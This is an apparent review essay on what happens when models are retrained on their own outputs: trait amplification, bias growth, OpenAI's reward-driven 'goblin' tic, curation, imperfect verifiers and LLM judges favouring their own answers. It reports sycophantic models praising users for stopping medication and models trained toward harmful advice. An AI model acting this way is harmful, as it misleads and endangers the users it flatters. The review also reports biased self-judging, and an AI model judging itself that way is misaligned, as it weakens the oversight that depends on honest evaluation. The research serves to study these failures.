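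The proof also requires a learner that improves at the same rate on every distribution it might face, including mixtures of human and model text. The measure of error must be convex, which means that the distance to a mixture is at most the weighted average of the distances to its parts. Many common measures qualify, but Wang, Niu and Li note that training by likelihood or cross-entropy doesn't directly satisfy their assumptions. Supervised fine-tuning minimises this kind of loss, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover a language model trained on a store.

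They also tested the idea on a language model with 125 million weights, fine-tuning it for 50 rounds on text from Wikipedia. Without human text, its output became extremely repetitive and it got worse at predicting unseen human text, but when 10% of the text was human, its output stayed varied and its predictions kept improving. This result is encouraging but doesn't fully test the theorem, because each round continued from the previous weights instead of retraining on the whole collection.

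There is no single safe percentage of human data. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) observe that an earlier lower bound on the share of human data needed can become meaningless when a model chooses among very many options, as language models do when they pick the next token. The earlier analysis used straight-line distance, which suits probabilities poorly. Marchi and colleagues used a measure designed for probabilities and found a different requirement.

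Some errors persist even with fresh data. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators that receive new real samples in every round. Truncation, or running only part of an ideal mathematical process, is enough to make such a model drift away from the real data. This doesn't contradict the guarantee, which assumes that the learner's error shrinks as data accumulates.

Model-made labels can also affect which information a later model uses. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) examines whether repeatedly generated labels cause software to discard relevant variables before training. If the site's model assigns labels without regard to whom a swear word is aimed at, software that keeps only the variables that predict those labels may discard the target.

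*Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can stabilise on a structured dataset instead of degrading, much as research on iterated learning suggests happens with human languages. The theory shows that decline isn't inevitable, but it covers only linear networks, so it doesn't show what a large language model would do.

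### Seven traits over repeated rounds

These theories mostly concern whether a model still matches the original data. An operator may care more about one habit, such as flattery or excessive caution. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether such habits grow when models train on their own outputs. An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.

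The researchers gave models one of seven traits: mystical bliss, a superstitious belief in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy (flattering agreement), misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, or misalignment, here meaning a tendency to give harmful advice such as risky financial tips. The models came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and had between 1 and 70 billion weights.

The researchers fine-tuned an initial model on a small set of examples that showed the trait, and called the result the seed model. The seed model answered a set of open-ended questions about everyday problems, and those answers became the training data for the next model. That model answered more questions to produce training data for the one after it, and so on. In the main supervised fine-tuning experiments, every round restarted from the initial model, so the trait could pass from one round to the next only through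 the answers.

GPT-4o-mini scored each model's trait and coherence from 1 to 100, using answers to 12 test questions. A run counted as amplification if the trait score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's:

max over j ≥ 4 of [s(M_j) − s(M_seed)] ≥ 15

Here s is the trait score and M_j is the model after round *j*. If the seed model scored 40, a later model had to reach 55. The threshold keeps noise in the scores from counting as growth, but it also misses smaller increases. A seed model that scored above 85 could never qualify.

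Under SFT, traits mostly stayed level or faded. Bliss remained roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per round, and with enough seed data it lasted for at least 20 rounds. Whether a trait grew depended on small details. The belief in luck grew when it was created with 24 examples and each round used 30 or 40 answers, but with 26 seed examples it almost disappeared by the sixth round.

Roe and colleagues reran settings in which a trait had grown stronger, using new random choices, to see whether it would do so again. In some reruns they kept the original seed model, and in others they also retrained it.

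| Trait | Amplified with original seed model | Amplified with retrained seed model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Belief in luck | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA pessimism | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All | 43 of 170 | 1 of 170 |

The single success among the retrained models may understate how often amplification occurs when a habit is already established. The researchers had used barely enough examples to create some traits, and many retrained models never acquired the trait, which left nothing to amplify. For a site whose model already has a habit, the results with the original seed model are more relevant. In those results, amplification occurred in anywhere from none of the repeats for belief in luck to more than half for hopelessness.

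The researchers also had models write free-form documents instead of answers, to imitate pretraining on web text that contains model output. They tested bliss, misalignment and NVIDIA pessimism in four models. Only 12 of 270 runs amplified the trait being tested. In the largest model, bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but held steady or faded with 50. These cases were easier to reproduce than most under SFT, since the trait still grew in some of them when the researchers changed the batch size or learning rate.

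### Preference training and restarting

Traits grew much more reliably under DPO, which trains a model to favour chosen answers over rejected ones. In each round, the chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model. Training continued from the latest model's weights, as might happen if a company kept updating a product whose users preferred the newest version. In a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment hardly at all. Belief in luck grew in every run with at least 80 pairs of answers per round.

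When each round restarted from the initial model instead, belief in luck and misanthropy didn't rise significantly, with one exception. With a constant learning rate and a large dataset, the trait did rise, but it stopped growing after the second round.

A simple mathematical model shows why restarting matters so much. It measures a trait by its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the share of answers that show the trait. Suppose the initial model shows the trait in 5% of answers and the seed model in 12.5%, a difference of 1 in log-odds. Suppose also that each round of DPO moves the model's log-odds by half the difference between the chosen and rejected answers.

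| DPO rounds after the seed model | Continue from latest model | Restart from initial model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 19% | 8% |
| 2 | 33% | 6% |
| 3 | 61% | 6% |
| 4 | 89% | 5% |

If each round continues training the same model, it adds half the current difference to the existing one, so the difference grows by a factor of 1.5. If each round restarts from the original model, the new model gets only the added half, so the difference halves. Even with restarts, the difference would grow if training moved the model by more than the whole difference. More data or a higher learning rate could cause this, which may explain the exception.

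Continuing from the latest weights wasn't enough by itself to amplify a trait. Document training without restarts didn't produce significant amplification, and under SFT, hopelessness behaved similarly with and without restarts. Imitation doesn't reward a model for going beyond its training data, whereas DPO rewards it for moving further from the rejected answers. The trait still grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds earlier instead of the initial model, because the newer model still showed more of the trait than the older one.

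### Loss of coherence

The traits that grew under SFT and document training usually damaged the models' writing. Models whose trait was belief in luck ended up answering mostly with lucky emojis, which the judge gave close to the maximum score. Models whose trait was hopelessness repeated "I'm sorry" or kept saying they had tried everything. Roe and colleagues see this damage as a partial natural defence, since people would notice such a model and stop using it.

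Watching for worse prose is a weaker defence in the cases that matter most. Sycophantic models remained fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Under continual DPO, coherence scores often stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. The answers also became less predictable as belief in luck grew, so a check for repetition could have missed the change. A moderation model that outputs only "keep" or "remove" writes no prose that could get worse, and its answers would look normal even if it removed every mild swear word.

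Roe and colleagues' experiments were far smaller than the training of leading models. They used small datasets, single questions without follow-up and only two model families, and they changed the models through small adapters. More data made traits more stable in their tests, but they warn that this might not hold for large-scale pretraining.

### Two studies that found growing bias

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (August 2026), Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin reported that gender bias grew when a model was trained on biographies it had generated. They used a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 27,752 human-written biographies, balanced across 28 professions.

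The experiment compared three ways of training over five rounds. The first used the human-written biographies in every round. The second used new synthetic biographies in each round but restarted from the same earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. The third also used new synthetic biographies in each round but continued from the latest model. To write a biography, the model either continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written one or imitated three human-written examples chosen at random from the same profession.

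The researchers tested each model on human biographies it hadn't seen, asking it to choose between the person's real profession and a similar one. For each profession, they subtracted the model's accuracy on women from its accuracy on men. The gap in the table is the root mean square of these differences, in percentage points. After the initial training on human biographies, the gap was 13.2 and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 42.1.

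| Training data and starting point | Highest gap | Gap after final round | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies | 13.2 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| Continued biographies, restart | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1 |
| Imitated examples, restart | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3 |
| Continued biographies, no restart | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Imitated examples, no restart | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

The human-only runs show that repeated training didn't widen the gap by itself, so the synthetic text probably did. But the increase didn't always compound. When the model continued human biographies and restarted each round, the gap rose from 13.2 to 17.5 in the first round and then varied between 14.2 and 18.3, so most of the change came from switching to synthetic text once. In the last row, the gap eventually fell, but this wasn't much of a recovery, because the model's accuracy at identifying professions also fell,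 from 80% to 72%.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that restarting partly reduces the problem. It clearly preserved more general knowledge, but its effect on bias is less certain, because one of the two restarted versions ended with a larger gap than its counterpart. The gap is also sensitive to noise, because the differences are squared and random swings in either direction therefore increase it. In one series, the gap for physicians went from 15 points to 44 and back to 12, while other professions changed more steadily. In the same series, the model's accuracy on male nurses went from 9 points below its accuracy on female nurses to 43 points below.

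Other measures of bias gave conflicting results. In the series with the largest gap, a score based on gendered stereotypes doubled, while the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred the stereotypical version ended slightly lower than it began.

The researchers also report that bias grew before standard measures showed a serious decline. In the first round of that series, the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely changed. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, improved throughout. But they calculated it on each round's training data, so the improvement may mean only that the synthetic text became easier to predict. MMLU scores also fell in the human-only runs, so synthetic text can't account for all of the drop in MMLU.

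In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied political bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They fine-tuned it on 1,518 American news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote a new version of each article by continuing the article's title and successive passages, always choosing the most probable text. The researchers used these versions as the next training set and continued the process for ten rounds.

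A classifier judged 46.8% of the original GPT-2's articles to be right-leaning. That share rose to 53.7% after the model was trained on the balanced human articles, and peaked at 67.6% in the sixth synthetic round. The text also became repetitive and eventually incoherent. The classifier had learned from ordinary human articles, so this makes the figures less reliable.

Keeping human data in the training sets reversed the trend. When 10% of each training set consisted of the original articles, 41.9% of the output was right-leaning after ten rounds. Adding each round's output to all the earlier data gave 42.7%. Both methods also prevented most of the decline in text quality.

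In another experiment, the researchers started with only centrist articles. The centrist share of the output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, even with 10% human text in each round. They take this as evidence that preventing collapse doesn't necessarily prevent bias from growing. But all the human articles were centrist, so the model's output moved closer to them. The theory of contaminated training predicts this result for biased human data. A site whose human decisions are biased would face the same problem.

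The researchers also looked for changes in GPT-2's neurons that accompanied changes in bias or text quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 had weights linked to bias, 1,033 to quality, and 389 to both. The researchers interpret the small overlap as evidence of different mechanisms, but two unrelated sets of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance. The result therefore suggests that the sets are independent, not that the two processes are separate in the model.

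### Why the results differ

The most important difference may be where the tendency came from. Roe and colleagues added traits that the initial model mostly lacked, so restarting pulled the model away from them. GPT-2 and the Qwen2.5 model had learned political or gender associations before the synthetic rounds began. Restarting a biased model returns it to that bias, which synthetic text can then reinforce, so the pull towards the prior may have supported the bias in those studies.

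| | Seven traits | Gender bias | Political bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tendency | Added by researchers | Earlier training | Earlier training |
| Size of model | 1–70 billion weights | 0.5 billion | About 0.1 billion |
| How the model wrote text | Random sampling | Random sampling | Most probable text |
| Standard for growth | At least 15 points, from round four | Any increase | Any increase |

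The studies also set different standards for growth, so they disagree partly about whether a moderate increase counts. The right-leaning share of GPT-2's output rose by 13.9 points at its peak, which would have fallen just short of Roe and colleagues' threshold if the scales were comparable. The largest increase in the gender gap was 7.2 points.

Always choosing the most probable text could explain some of the growth in GPT-2's bias, because it can turn a slight lean into a consistent one. Proskurina and colleagues sampled at random, so this can't explain the gender result.

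Model size and training method may also matter. The bias studies used much smaller models, and Proskurina and colleagues changed all the weights instead of training adapters. Small models may pick up accidental patterns more easily or lose abilities that limit a bias. The existing results don't show which explanation is right, because the studies differ in several ways at once. It would be useful to add a trait to a model that already has a bias from its earlier training, then compare the two over the same rounds.

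### Training on a store filled by retrieval

A moderation site that trains its model on its store combines this loop with write-back. While the model's weights stay fixed, its prior shifts the store in one direction. Training changes the prior, so the timing of training can determine where the store settles.

Training a model on its own outputs can make a temporary drift permanent, even if it doesn't amplify it. In the earlier example, human moderators removed 10% of comments with mild swearing, the model's prior for removal was 60%, and the share of removals rose to 39% after three rounds of write-back. Suppose the site now trains the model until its prior matches the store. The examples and the prior will both favour removal 39% of the time, so the rate will stay there on average. If the site had trained on the original human decisions, the rate would have stayed near 10%.

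Keeping human decisions in the training set helps, but a new topic may have almost no human decisions. Retrieval can then produce hundreds of similar answers from one early mistake, and the training loss counts each one separately. The site should have people decide a random sample of new comments in every period and on every major topic, without seeing the model's suggestions, to come closer to the conditions of the contaminated-training theory.

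Restarting from the original model is a sensible default, especially for DPO. It prevents changes to the weights from building up, but it doesn't clean the data or remove a bias the original model already had. The site should keep that checkpoint and test it for the habit in question. It should also avoid treating the latest model's answers as preferred just because they are newer. When a moderator working without suggestions corrects an answer, training on the original and corrected versions as a pair can push the model back towards human judgement.

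None of these experiments retrieved earlier model answers as prompt examples and then trained a model on the outputs. Proskurina and colleagues came close by putting three biographies in the prompt, but those were human-written and chosen at random. Self-Instruct put some model-written instructions in its prompts and later trained on the results, but it didn't retrieve similar cases or repeat the training. Retrieved human examples might keep the training data close to human practice, but retrieved model answers might reinforce a habit through both the prompt and the weights. The strength of that combined effect can't be determined from experiments that only reuse outputs as examples or only train on them.

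## When a reward or filter picks what is reused

Most systems that reuse model outputs keep only some of them. Users choose the picture they like best, a reward scores answers during training, or software throws out entries that fail a check. This selection can make a rare pattern common even if the model copies its training data faithfully. It can also remove errors if the filter rejects them.

### How selection changes the odds

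Suppose the moderation site's model writes a short explanation for each decision, and 1% of the explanations contain a joke. Reviewers keep 30% of the explanations with a joke and 20% of the others as training data. Of 10,000 explanations, 100 contain a joke, and the reviewers keep 30 of those and 1,980 of the rest. Jokes now appear in about 1.5% of the training data. If the next model reproduces what it trains on, it will include a joke about 1.5% of the time, and the reviewers will select again from its explanations.

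Let *r* be the rate at which reviewers keep outputs with the feature, divided by the rate for outputs without it. Here *r* is 30 / 20, or 1.5. If a share *p* of outputs has the feature, then

next p = r·p / (r·p + 1 − p)

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, p / (1 − p), because each round multiplies the odds by *r*. This table starts from 1%.

| Round | r = 1.1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
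| 1 | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.2% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 4.9% | 13.9% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 10.3% | 39.3% |
| 8 | 2.1% | 20.6% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 36.8% | 91.2% |

With *r* at 1.5, the share rises by about 6 percentage points in the first five rounds and about 30 in the next five, and it passes one half in the twelfth. While the feature is rare, the gain is close to *r*, so any *r* above 1 makes the share grow. Without other data, the only stable end point is then 100%. An *r* below 1 makes the share shrink. If a filter keeps wrong answers half as often as right ones, an error rate of 10% falls to about 0.3% after five rounds.

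Including unselected human text limits the feature's spread. Suppose part of each training set is human writing in which 1% of explanations contain a joke, and *r* is 1.5 for the rest of the set.

| Human share of each training set | Where the share of jokes settles |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 70% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 50% | 1.9% |

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a real case of a rewarded habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but a bigger one with GPT-5.4 prompted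 another investigation.

Most mentions of "goblin" came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, which came with instructions to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared outputs with and without creature words that the model had produced for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher.

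Training applied this reward only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions. Even so, as creature words became more common in responses with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. OpenAI also searched the supervised fine-tuning data of GPT-5.5, a later model, and found many entries containing the two words. "Raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were justified.

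OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which is to avoid mentioning goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

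### Did reuse spread the habit?

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some rewarded outputs contain a verbal tic, the model produces the tic more often, and fine-tuning on those outputs strengthens it further. The evidence is much better for the early steps than for the effect of fine-tuning.

The comparison of outputs for the same task is good evidence that the reward favoured creature words, but it isn't conclusive, because answers that mentioned goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the answer again would have tested whether the word itself raised the score.

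The goblin habit can spread to other prompts without reuse, because the same weights produce answers with and without the Nerdy instructions. A change that makes goblins more likely in one setting can make them more likely in the other. Reinforcement learning also repeats its selection many times within one training run, which can multiply the odds of a word even if no output enters a later dataset. OpenAI attributes the broader habit to transfer from the Nerdy training, and says reuse can also spread or reinforce it.

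OpenAI found creature words in the fine-tuning data, so reuse could have reinforced them, but OpenAI doesn't report how often they appeared or compare models trained with and without those entries. The most suggestive evidence for reuse is that GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. But GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had identified the reward, so the reward could have affected it directly.

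The size of the increase also can't show whether the reward or the reuse caused it. A 175% rise in a rare word multiplies its odds by about 2.75. Two or three rounds of reuse with *r* at 1.5 would do that, and so would one training run with stronger selection. OpenAI's fixes changed both the reward and the reused outputs, so to separate the effects it would need to train otherwise identical models with and without each.

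Later commentary hasn't filled this gap. The Decoder's article presents the feedback loop as the cause of the spread, but relies on OpenAI's account. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the goblins are the paperclips*, argues that the habit was easy to catch because it involved one searchable noun. Shifts in formatting, in how often a model uses its tools or in how it frames ambiguous questions would be much harder to spot. If a moderation model became slightly stricter, there would be no unusual word to search for.

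### Curating towards a preference

Selection can also improve a model if the people selecting have good taste. The image generator Midjourney shows users four pictures for each request, and a public dataset collects the ones they choose to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when models repeatedly train on such choices.

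In their model, a user sees *K* outputs and picks output *x* with a probability proportional to e^s(x), where s(x) is a score for how much people like it. If *K* is very large and the next model learns the chosen outputs perfectly, then

next p(x) = p(x) · e^s(x) / average of e^s

The odds rule applies here too, so a feature that adds 0.41 to the score has an *r* of e^0.41, or about 1.5. Selection is weaker when users choose among only a few outputs. If this feature is rare, its odds grow by a factor of 1.2 when users choose between two outputs and about 1.33 when they choose among four.

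Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^s rises each round until the model produces only outputs with the highest score, losing those the curators like less. They also compared curation with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training raises a score while a penalty keeps the model near its starting point. With very large *K*, *t* rounds of curation give the same result as that method with a penalty of strength 1/*t*. Each further round therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty, although nobody has given the model a reward.

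The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures, and 2,500 were kept using a score. When the score was a classifier's estimate that a picture showed an aeroplane, the output became almost all aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the score was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, the classes still became increasingly unequal, because its confidence was higher for some classes than for others. A quality filter can therefore change the subject matter unintentionally.

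When two-thirds of each training set was real pictures, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average score still rose. The theory gives a limit on how far the model can move from the reference data, but only if the ratio of curated to reference data is below 1 / (K − 1), where K is the number of outputs users choose among. With four outputs, curated data must make up less than a quarter of the total.

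Later work drops the assumption that preferences are fixed and honest. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studied curators who try to steer the model away from what users want. Adding real pictures moved the output back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount wasn't enough to defend against the attack. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets users' tastes change in response to the model, which adds the risk of preference drift to that of lost diversity. Reference data again has a stabilising effect, and the paper proposes a way to choose the data and its weight. Such drift is plausible because participants in Glickman and Sharot's research gradually adopted a network's bias.

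### How good a verifier has to be

A verifier is a person or program that accepts or rejects outputs before reuse. It doesn't have to be perfect. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derived a condition for tasks with two equally common labels. Let *e* be the share of generated labels that are wrong, φ the share of right labels that the verifier keeps and ψ the share of wrong labels that it keeps. Training succeeds if

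e < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

This is the same as requiring (1 − e)φ > eψ, so most of the surviving labels must be right. The table applies the condition to 100 labels, 70 of them wrong.

| Verifier | Highest error rate it can handle | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 50% | 30 | 70 |
| Keeps 90% of right, 50% of wrong | 64% | 27 | 35 |
| Keeps 90% of right, 30% of wrong | 75% | 27 | 21 |
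| Keeps only right labels | 100% | 30 | 0 |

With unlimited data, the trained classifier is always right on one side of the threshold and always wrong on the other, because it learns whichever pattern most labels follow. Real results are less extreme, and the proof assumes uniform error rates across the data.

That assumption matters for the moderation site. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 new decisions concern ordinary comments, and 5% of these are wrong. The other 100 concern mild swearing, and 60 of these are wrong removals. The verifier is a model that shares the bias against swearing. On ordinary comments it keeps 90% of right decisions and 30% of wrong ones, but on swearing it keeps 30% of right decisions and 90% of wrong ones. Overall, 92% of the decisions it keeps are right, which easily meets the condition, but 82% of the swearing decisions it keeps are wrong.

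Feng and colleagues tested their idea on a harder task, in which a small transformer calculated the eigenvalues of matrices, numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. The model's usual answer was within 1% of the truth in 20.2% of cases. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases. But the model's own probabilities were a poor way to choose among them, since the candidate it rated most probable was that accurate in only 19.2% of cases.

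A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers was worse than the model that wrote them. Filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. A verifier that kept every right answer had to reject a little under half of the wrong ones for the new model to improve on the old. At that rejection rate, about two-thirds of the answers it kept were still outside the 1% margin, so the condition for two labels was stricter than this task required. Unlike a wrong "remove" label, a numerical answer can be slightly wrong and still useful.

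A stronger model isn't always a better verifier. In a news summarization experiment, Llama 2 wrote summaries, and researchers compared ways to select some of them for training. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but using it to select from Llama 2's summaries worked about as well as choosing at random. Selecting the summaries that Llama 2 itself rated most probable worked better, and the model trained on them outperformed the original. This may be because these examples were easy to learn from, and because the pool included many articles that weren't in Llama 2's first training set. Selecting by overlap with human-written summaries worked best, but it requires having those summaries in advance.

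A verifier's errors matter more over many rounds. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) used linear regression to study a verifier that accepts data close to what its own estimate predicts. If the verifier is accurate enough, filtering at first reduces random error by more than the bias it adds. But as the amount of accepted data grows, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, wherever it started. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate.

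Suppose the right removal rate for some kind of comment is 10%, the model starts at 0%, and the verifier's standard corresponds to 30%. If each round closes a fifth of the remaining gap to that standard, the rate goes to 6%, 10.8%, 14.6% and 17.7%, and approaches 30%. The first two rounds bring the model closer to the right rate and every later round takes it further away, so an operator who tested only the first two would conclude that the filter works.

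Yi and colleagues saw lasting gains in an experiment with handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on 500 real pictures, then retrained it 40 times on the 10% of its own pictures that a verifier rated most realistic. The generator reached 21.2 on a measure of distance from real pictures, close to the 17.6 reached by a generator trained on 60,000 real ones. The verifier had learned from 60,000 real pictures, so its ratings provided information that the generator lacked. With weaker verifiers, progress stopped early or reversed.

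### When models judge their own answers

Paying people to check outputs is expensive, so many projects use a language model as the verifier. The model may then rate its own outputs too highly, which is called self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with eight recent models. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. The study compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank that answer received from the other seven models.

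| Model | Average rank of its answers | Places higher when it judged itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.92 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.62 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.39 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 |

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. The effect was 1.26 places when the scoring criteria were removed, and showing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09. The effect was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, at 0.53 to 0.62 places. Judges also ranked the two answers from their own company's models 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did, but this figure includes each judge's own answer, so it doesn't isolate a preference for related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference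 Bias* (2026) gives more direct evidence of that preference, from models that process images and text. In nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models, the judge favoured the related model.

Comparing judges on the same answer controls for answer quality, but it doesn't show which judge is right. The doctors' review that could help decide this is still incomplete. Random errors could also look like self-preference in a weak model. A judge that ranked answers at random would place its own at 4.5 on average, which would look generous if the judge were Qwen and harsh if it were Claude Opus 5. Random error therefore can't explain why the models with above-average answers also favoured themselves.

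Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found that uncertainty explained most of the self-preference in earlier studies. They looked at questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, replaced it with another model's equally poor answer, and checked whether the judge became less likely to vote for it. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. On a general knowledge test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers 35.5% of the vote, just 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The larger Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers 62.0%, which was 19.3 points more than it gave other models', so some models had a real bias. Most of the models tested were from 2024 or earlier.

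A judge that is merely uncertain weakens the filter by letting through mistakes from every source, but a judge that favours its own style makes *r* greater than 1 for that style, so the style spreads through the feedback loop.

Style does seem to cause much of the self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story requirements that models, including the judge itself, had picked from a shared list, so the items carried no trace of anyone's writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know the source. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, even if the label was false. In the medical test, however, names made little difference, so hiding the source is an easy precaution but won't reliably remove the bias.

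A one-word decision such as "remove" has no writing style, so a moderation model may show no self-preference when it checks such decisions. If the model is biased against swearing, it can still approve its own wrong removals, and hiding who made them doesn't prevent this.

### Preference leakage

A model acting as judge can be biased towards a different model if the two are related. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on answers from a larger model, then had that larger model judge the students. In most pairings, judges favoured the students trained on their own answers.

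The researchers calculated how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of two judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Google's Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's excess is 10 points, or 20% of the average. The leakage score averages this percentage over both judges and their students. This table shows how the score varied with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data.

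| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative from the same family | 2.8% |

The second row is the closest to a feedback loop. One model was trained on the judge's answers and a second on the first model's answers, and the judge still favoured the second model almost as strongly. A site that fine-tunes its own model on GPT-4o's answers, then trains a successor on that model's answers, can't treat GPT-4o as an independent judge of either model.

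The effect also depended on the training method. Supervised fine-tuning gave the 23.6%, while DPO on the larger model's preferences gave 5.2%. Putting four of the larger model's answers in the prompt as demonstrations gave −2.7%, so there was no leakage from examples alone in this test. The DPO figure comes from one round of training, whereas traits grew under continual DPO in Roe and colleagues' experiments. These comparisons used only one pair of judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and the effect varied a lot between pairs. It was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The judges date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for newer models.

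The judges identified their own students' answers at rates around chance. A small trained classifier sorted answers among the three students with 82.4% accuracy, so the answers did contain detectable traces of their source. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. Leakage was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on subjective ones.

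A site might use the same model, or related models, to write explanations, choose which ones to keep and score the next model. The scores can then rise every round even if readers don't find the explanations any better.

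## Measuring amplification and limiting it

To find out whether reuse is strengthening a habit, an operator needs measurements that the habit can't influence. The moderation site can first record where each answer came from, then have people judge a sample of comments without seeing past cases, run the model on some comments without retrieval, test for copying, estimate the gain, and act on the results. The records and extra model runs are cheap. The human judgements cost more, but the site needs them to tell whether its decisions are getting better or only changing.

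### Keeping records

For each stored decision, the site should record who or what made it, which examples were in the prompt and in what order, and which version of the rules applied. It should distinguish decisions by people who worked unaided, decisions by people who saw a suggestion or past cases, model answers that a person checked, and model answers that nobody checked. A single "human" label would be too broad, because a moderator who saw the model's suggestion may have just followed it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends similar records for the memories of AI agents, covering each item's lineage, validity, trustworthiness and later uses.

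A label showing where an answer came from doesn't show that the answer is right. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a system for managing agents' memories, gives the example of a booking confirmation that remains authentic after someone cancels the booking. Similarly, an unaided moderator's decision may now be wrong because the site has since changed its rules.

### When nobody recorded the origin

Many stores already contain answers of unknown origin, but long model-written texts are now fairly easy to recognise. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, 2026) simply asked language models who had written each of 36,427 documents, which averaged about 750 words. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully model-made texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones, matching the commercial detector Pangram 4.1. Leading models caught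 only about 77% to 81% of the texts in which the ideas came from a person but a model had written or polished the prose, partly because some of the edits were very light.

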